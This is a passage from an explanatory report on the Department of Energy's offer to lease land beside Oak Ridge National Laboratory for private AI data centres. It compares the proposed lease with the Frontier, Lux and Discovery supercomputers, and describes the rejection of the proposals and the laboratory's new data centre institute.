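| Chips | A share of advanced chips made in the US, or a plan to qualify them for use | Possible preference for domestic suppliers |
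| Foreign investment | Reporting, with limits on national security grounds | Majority domestic ownership and continuing review |

DOE's April 2025 request for information kept closely to Biden's targets of starting construction by the beginning of 2026 and reaching full operation by the end of 2027. DOE had already left out the clean power condition, as Perkins Coie pointed out, although Biden's order was still in force.

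Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, in a single sentence of order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order mainly concerns faster permits, federal land and financial support. It covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, and does not replace Biden's conditions on clean power, model evaluation or the security of model weights. DOE could have added its own versions of those conditions to the Oak Ridge offer but chose not to.

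Trump revoked Biden's order before DOE had invited bids under it, so nobody knows whether developers would have accepted the conditions. Leases would have let the government examine powerful models without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But a company that disliked the conditions could have built on private land, leaving the government with neither the data centre nor the right to evaluate the company's models.

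The evaluation condition would also have been awkward to apply at Oak Ridge. Biden placed the duty on the owners and operators of data centres, but it covered any model that anyone developed, ran or stored there. If the tenant was a property developer renting computing power to an AI company, the developer would have had to write the same duty into its contract with that company.

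## How a private data centre would have related to the government supercomputers

A private data centre beside ORNL would have belonged to the tenant and served the tenant's customers. It would have been separate from Oak Ridge's supercomputers, which include some of the most powerful in the world. DOE owns one of these, Frontier, and researchers apply for time on it. DOE and the chipmaker AMD are jointly paying for a newer machine, Lux, and half of its time is for AMD and paying partners.

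### The government machines

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) is the part of ORNL that runs Frontier and related supercomputers. It has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four was once the fastest in the world, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). Frontier, the latest, was the first to pass the exascale threshold of a quintillion calculations per second.

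In June 2026, the twice-yearly TOP500 (2026) ranking placed Frontier third in the world. It ran at 1,353 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) and used about 24.6 megawatts of power. Frontier was still third in November, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы.

Companies also play a large role in government supercomputing. HPE built Frontier with AMD processors, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the laboratory. But they do this work for DOE, which reserves Frontier for research.

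On 27 October 2025, four weeks after inviting bids for the land, DOE announced two more machines for ORNL, Lux and Discovery. They are part of a $1 billion partnership with AMD, according to Bloomberg Government's *AMD and US Department of Energy Enter $1B AI Partnership* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented only Lux as a new kind of partnership. DOE bought Discovery in a more conventional way, through a competitive procurement.

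AMD is investing in Lux alongside DOE, and OLCF runs it on DOE's behalf. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD processors in over 500 nodes, the individual computers that make it up. Oak Ridge National Laboratory puts its capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one node running for one hour. Half of that goes to the Genesis Mission, a national programme in which DOE and its 17 laboratories are linking their computers, data and experiments. AMD uses some of the other half for development and testing, and the rest is for public or private partners who pay.

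Those partners have to be fairly large, because the minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to keep about 40 nodes running continuously. Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, and each minimum purchase would take a fifth of the rest. No more than five partners could therefore hold minimum contracts at once, even if AMD used none of the time itself. ORNL does not specify who owns the hardware.

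Lux missed DOE's target of early 2026, which TechInformed reported in *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. AMD later expected the first funded projects to start in October. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the world ranking in 14th place on 16 November. Its score of about 221 petaflops is roughly a sixth of Frontier's, but the ranking uses the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and AI training can use much less precision. ORNL gives Lux a peak of 20 quintillion calculations per second for this lower-precision work.

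Discovery is due in 2028 as Frontier's successor. HPE will build it with newer AMD processors, and ORNL expects it to combine simulation with AI and eventually quantum computing. It is meant to be more efficient while keeping energy use steady, a goal that TechRadar's *AMD and the US government sign $1 billion deal* describes as unproven.

The table compares Frontier and Lux with what DOE offered to companies in the RFP.

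| | Frontier | Lux | Private data centre at Site Area A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | DOE | Not specified | The tenant, on land leased from DOE |
| Funding | DOE | DOE and AMD | The tenant and its investors |
| Users | Researchers who apply for time | Genesis Mission projects, paying partners and AMD | The tenant's customers |
| Who decides what runs | DOE and OLCF | DOE for half the time, AMD and paying partners for most of the rest | The tenant and its customers, within the terms of the lease |

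### What DOE wanted for the laboratory

At the technology park, DOE wanted more AI computing and electricity, along with general support for its missions. At Site Area A, beside ORNL, it also hoped the project would help the laboratory.

The most specific of these goals was to find ways to support ORNL's needs in high-performance computing, AI and quantum computing from as early as October 2028. The Department of Energy said ORNL needed "secure, scalable, energy- and water-efficient infrastructure", which suggests it had buildings, power and cooling in mind as well as computing time. Bidders could also offer co-location services as part of their payment for the land. In co-location, one organisation houses another's computers in its building, so ORNL might have put some of its own machines in the private data centre.

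The date was realistic, if only just, because it fell midway through the range of opening dates that DOE's own timetable implied.

DOE also wanted infrastructure that would prioritise ORNL's "sovereign AI capabilities". It did not define the phrase, which usually refers to AI that a country can build and run under its own control. A data centre full of commercial customers would have given ORNL little such capability unless the laboratory was guaranteed use of some of the processors or space to install its own, and the RFP guaranteed neither.

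DOE also hoped for a consortium in which American technology companies would work on computing and its uses in industries such as energy, pharmaceuticals and aerospace. It wanted the tenant and its partners to collaborate with ORNL, and the regional economy to benefit.

In an April 2025 request for information, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked companies about possible operating models, including shared computing and credits for researchers. By September these had become options for bidders, who could offer computing time to DOE's researchers or propose to sell DOE data services or power, either as part of their payment for the land or under a separate contract.

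### How much more than a ground lease?

In the Department of Energy's announcement, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (2025), Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, said the RFP was "more than a ground lease" because it offered companies "a potential chance to anchor their partnership" with a national laboratory.

"Potential chance" is a fair description, because DOE took on no duty to buy computing and the tenant had no general duty to provide any to ORNL. The tenant had to keep its activities compatible with the laboratory's mission, but it could do that by not interfering with the laboratory's work.

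The selection rules added little incentive for bidders to work with ORNL. DOE asked those interested in Site Area A to describe how being near ORNL would make their project more innovative and economically valuable. The answers counted towards the project description, one of the two least important of the five selection factors.

A bidder could get more credit by offering computing time to DOE's researchers, since this came under the return to the government, one of the two most important factors. DOE said that a bidder's payment for the land should address the department's goals for the site, including those for ORNL. But in explaining how it would score this factor, DOE mentioned only the rent, the supporting analysis and whether the payment was compatible with a federal loan, so a bidder could not tell how much rent an offer of computing time was worth.

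DOE also listed four policy considerations outside the five factors. One was how far a project supported the site's missions by making computing and power available to the immediate area. This could have helped a bid that offered ORNL a lot, and perhaps decided between two otherwise similar proposals. But DOE said only that it "may also consider" these points, and it assigned them no weight.

DOE planned to negotiate with the bidders best suited to quickly building AI capacity for the commercial market, along with the electricity generation to power it. Its plan for these negotiations did not mention ORNL's needs.

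Gil was right that a company could have built a partnership with ORNL around the lease, but this would have depended on further agreements that nobody had yet negotiated. A company could also have won the lease by offering a high rent, strong finances and a fairly modest plan for working with the laboratory.

### What being next door was worth

DOE advertised the area's supply of engineers, technicians and skilled tradespeople, who are used to working in facilities that must not fail. This workforce would have helped a data centre to recruit, although the data centre might have had to compete with the laboratory for the same people. The fibre network was another advantage, but a company did not need to be beside ORNL to use it.

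Being next door would have been more useful for research on the physical infrastructure of data centres. DOE asked bidders whether they planned to reuse waste heat and who would take it. ORNL tests new technology on its own heat distribution networks and small campus power grid. A neighbouring data centre might have supplied heat to the laboratory, or let ORNL's engineers test cooling equipment at commercial scale. Distance matters for such projects because heat is hard to move far.

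The lease would not have given the tenant access to Frontier. Site Area A is outside ORNL's fence, which would have made it easier for the tenant's staff and contractors to come and go but would also have kept them separate from the laboratory. Lux is more closely connected to Frontier. It uses the same storage system and level of security controls, so a partner with time on both machines can produce data on Frontier and then train an AI model on Lux. OLCF can arrange this because it runs both. The tenant would have had to negotiate the connection, the security rules and the right to use the data.

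A company that mainly wanted to use a government supercomputer could apply to buy time on Lux for a period of six months to five years. It would not have to lease 95 acres, and others would handle the building, the power supply and the eventual demolition.

The tenant would not have received a share of Frontier's electricity unless DOE agreed to a connection. At the density planned for Paducah, a data centre covering the whole of Site Area A would have used about 245 megawatts, ten times as much as Frontier. A tenant on that scale would have had to get its power from TVA or a new plant, however close it was to the laboratory.

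### What went ahead without the lease

On 26 February 2026, about a month after DOE paused its land offers, ORNL launched the Next Generation Data Centers Institute. The institute is a research group within the laboratory and does not rent out computing. FedScoop describes it as a hub for work with other national laboratories, industry, utilities and states. Its director is Tom King, a longtime electric grid researcher, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *King named director of ORNL's Next-Generation Data Centers Institute*.

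The institute works on cooling, power equipment inside data centres, data centres' connection to the grid, the scheduling of computing work, and security. It also models how AI infrastructure will affect energy, jobs and materials into the 2030s and beyond. Several of these subjects relate to the objections to data centres around Oak Ridge. For example, a data centre that can delay some of its work when electricity is scarce puts less strain on the grid. The institute can also draw on an existing ORNL project that helps utilities, states and developers estimate the costs and benefits of upgrading infrastructure for data centres.

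AMD, Nvidia, the cooling company Carrier and the chemicals company Chemours welcomed the institute. In its launch announcement, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) still cited DOE's selection of the Reservation for large AI data centres as a sign that the land was suitable. A commercial data centre next door would have been a convenient place to test the institute's ideas, but ORNL can also test them on its own power grid, heating networks and computing facilities.

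Other parts of the collaboration DOE wanted have also gone ahead. The Genesis Mission has a consortium of national laboratories, companies and universities. In November 2026 ORNL, IBM and AMD launched a joint platform for quantum error correction, according to ORNL's *The Genesis Mission*. These projects partly overlap with the consortium in the RFP, but they do not provide the large amount of new, privately funded computing capacity that the lease might have added.

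There is no evidence that rejecting the proposals changed OLCF's plans. DOE announced Lux and Discovery five weeks before the proposals were due, and neither machine depended on a tenant at Site Area A. Lux entered the world ranking almost three months after the rejection became public, and ORNL still lists both machines among the main systems of the Genesis Mission. Hellbender Press mentioned the new institute in its article on the rejection but reported no consequences for the supercomputers.

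It is less clear how DOE will meet the needs it expected ORNL to have from October 2028. Discovery may meet some of them. If the laboratory also needs more building space, power or cooling than it has now, DOE will have to provide them itself or find another partner.
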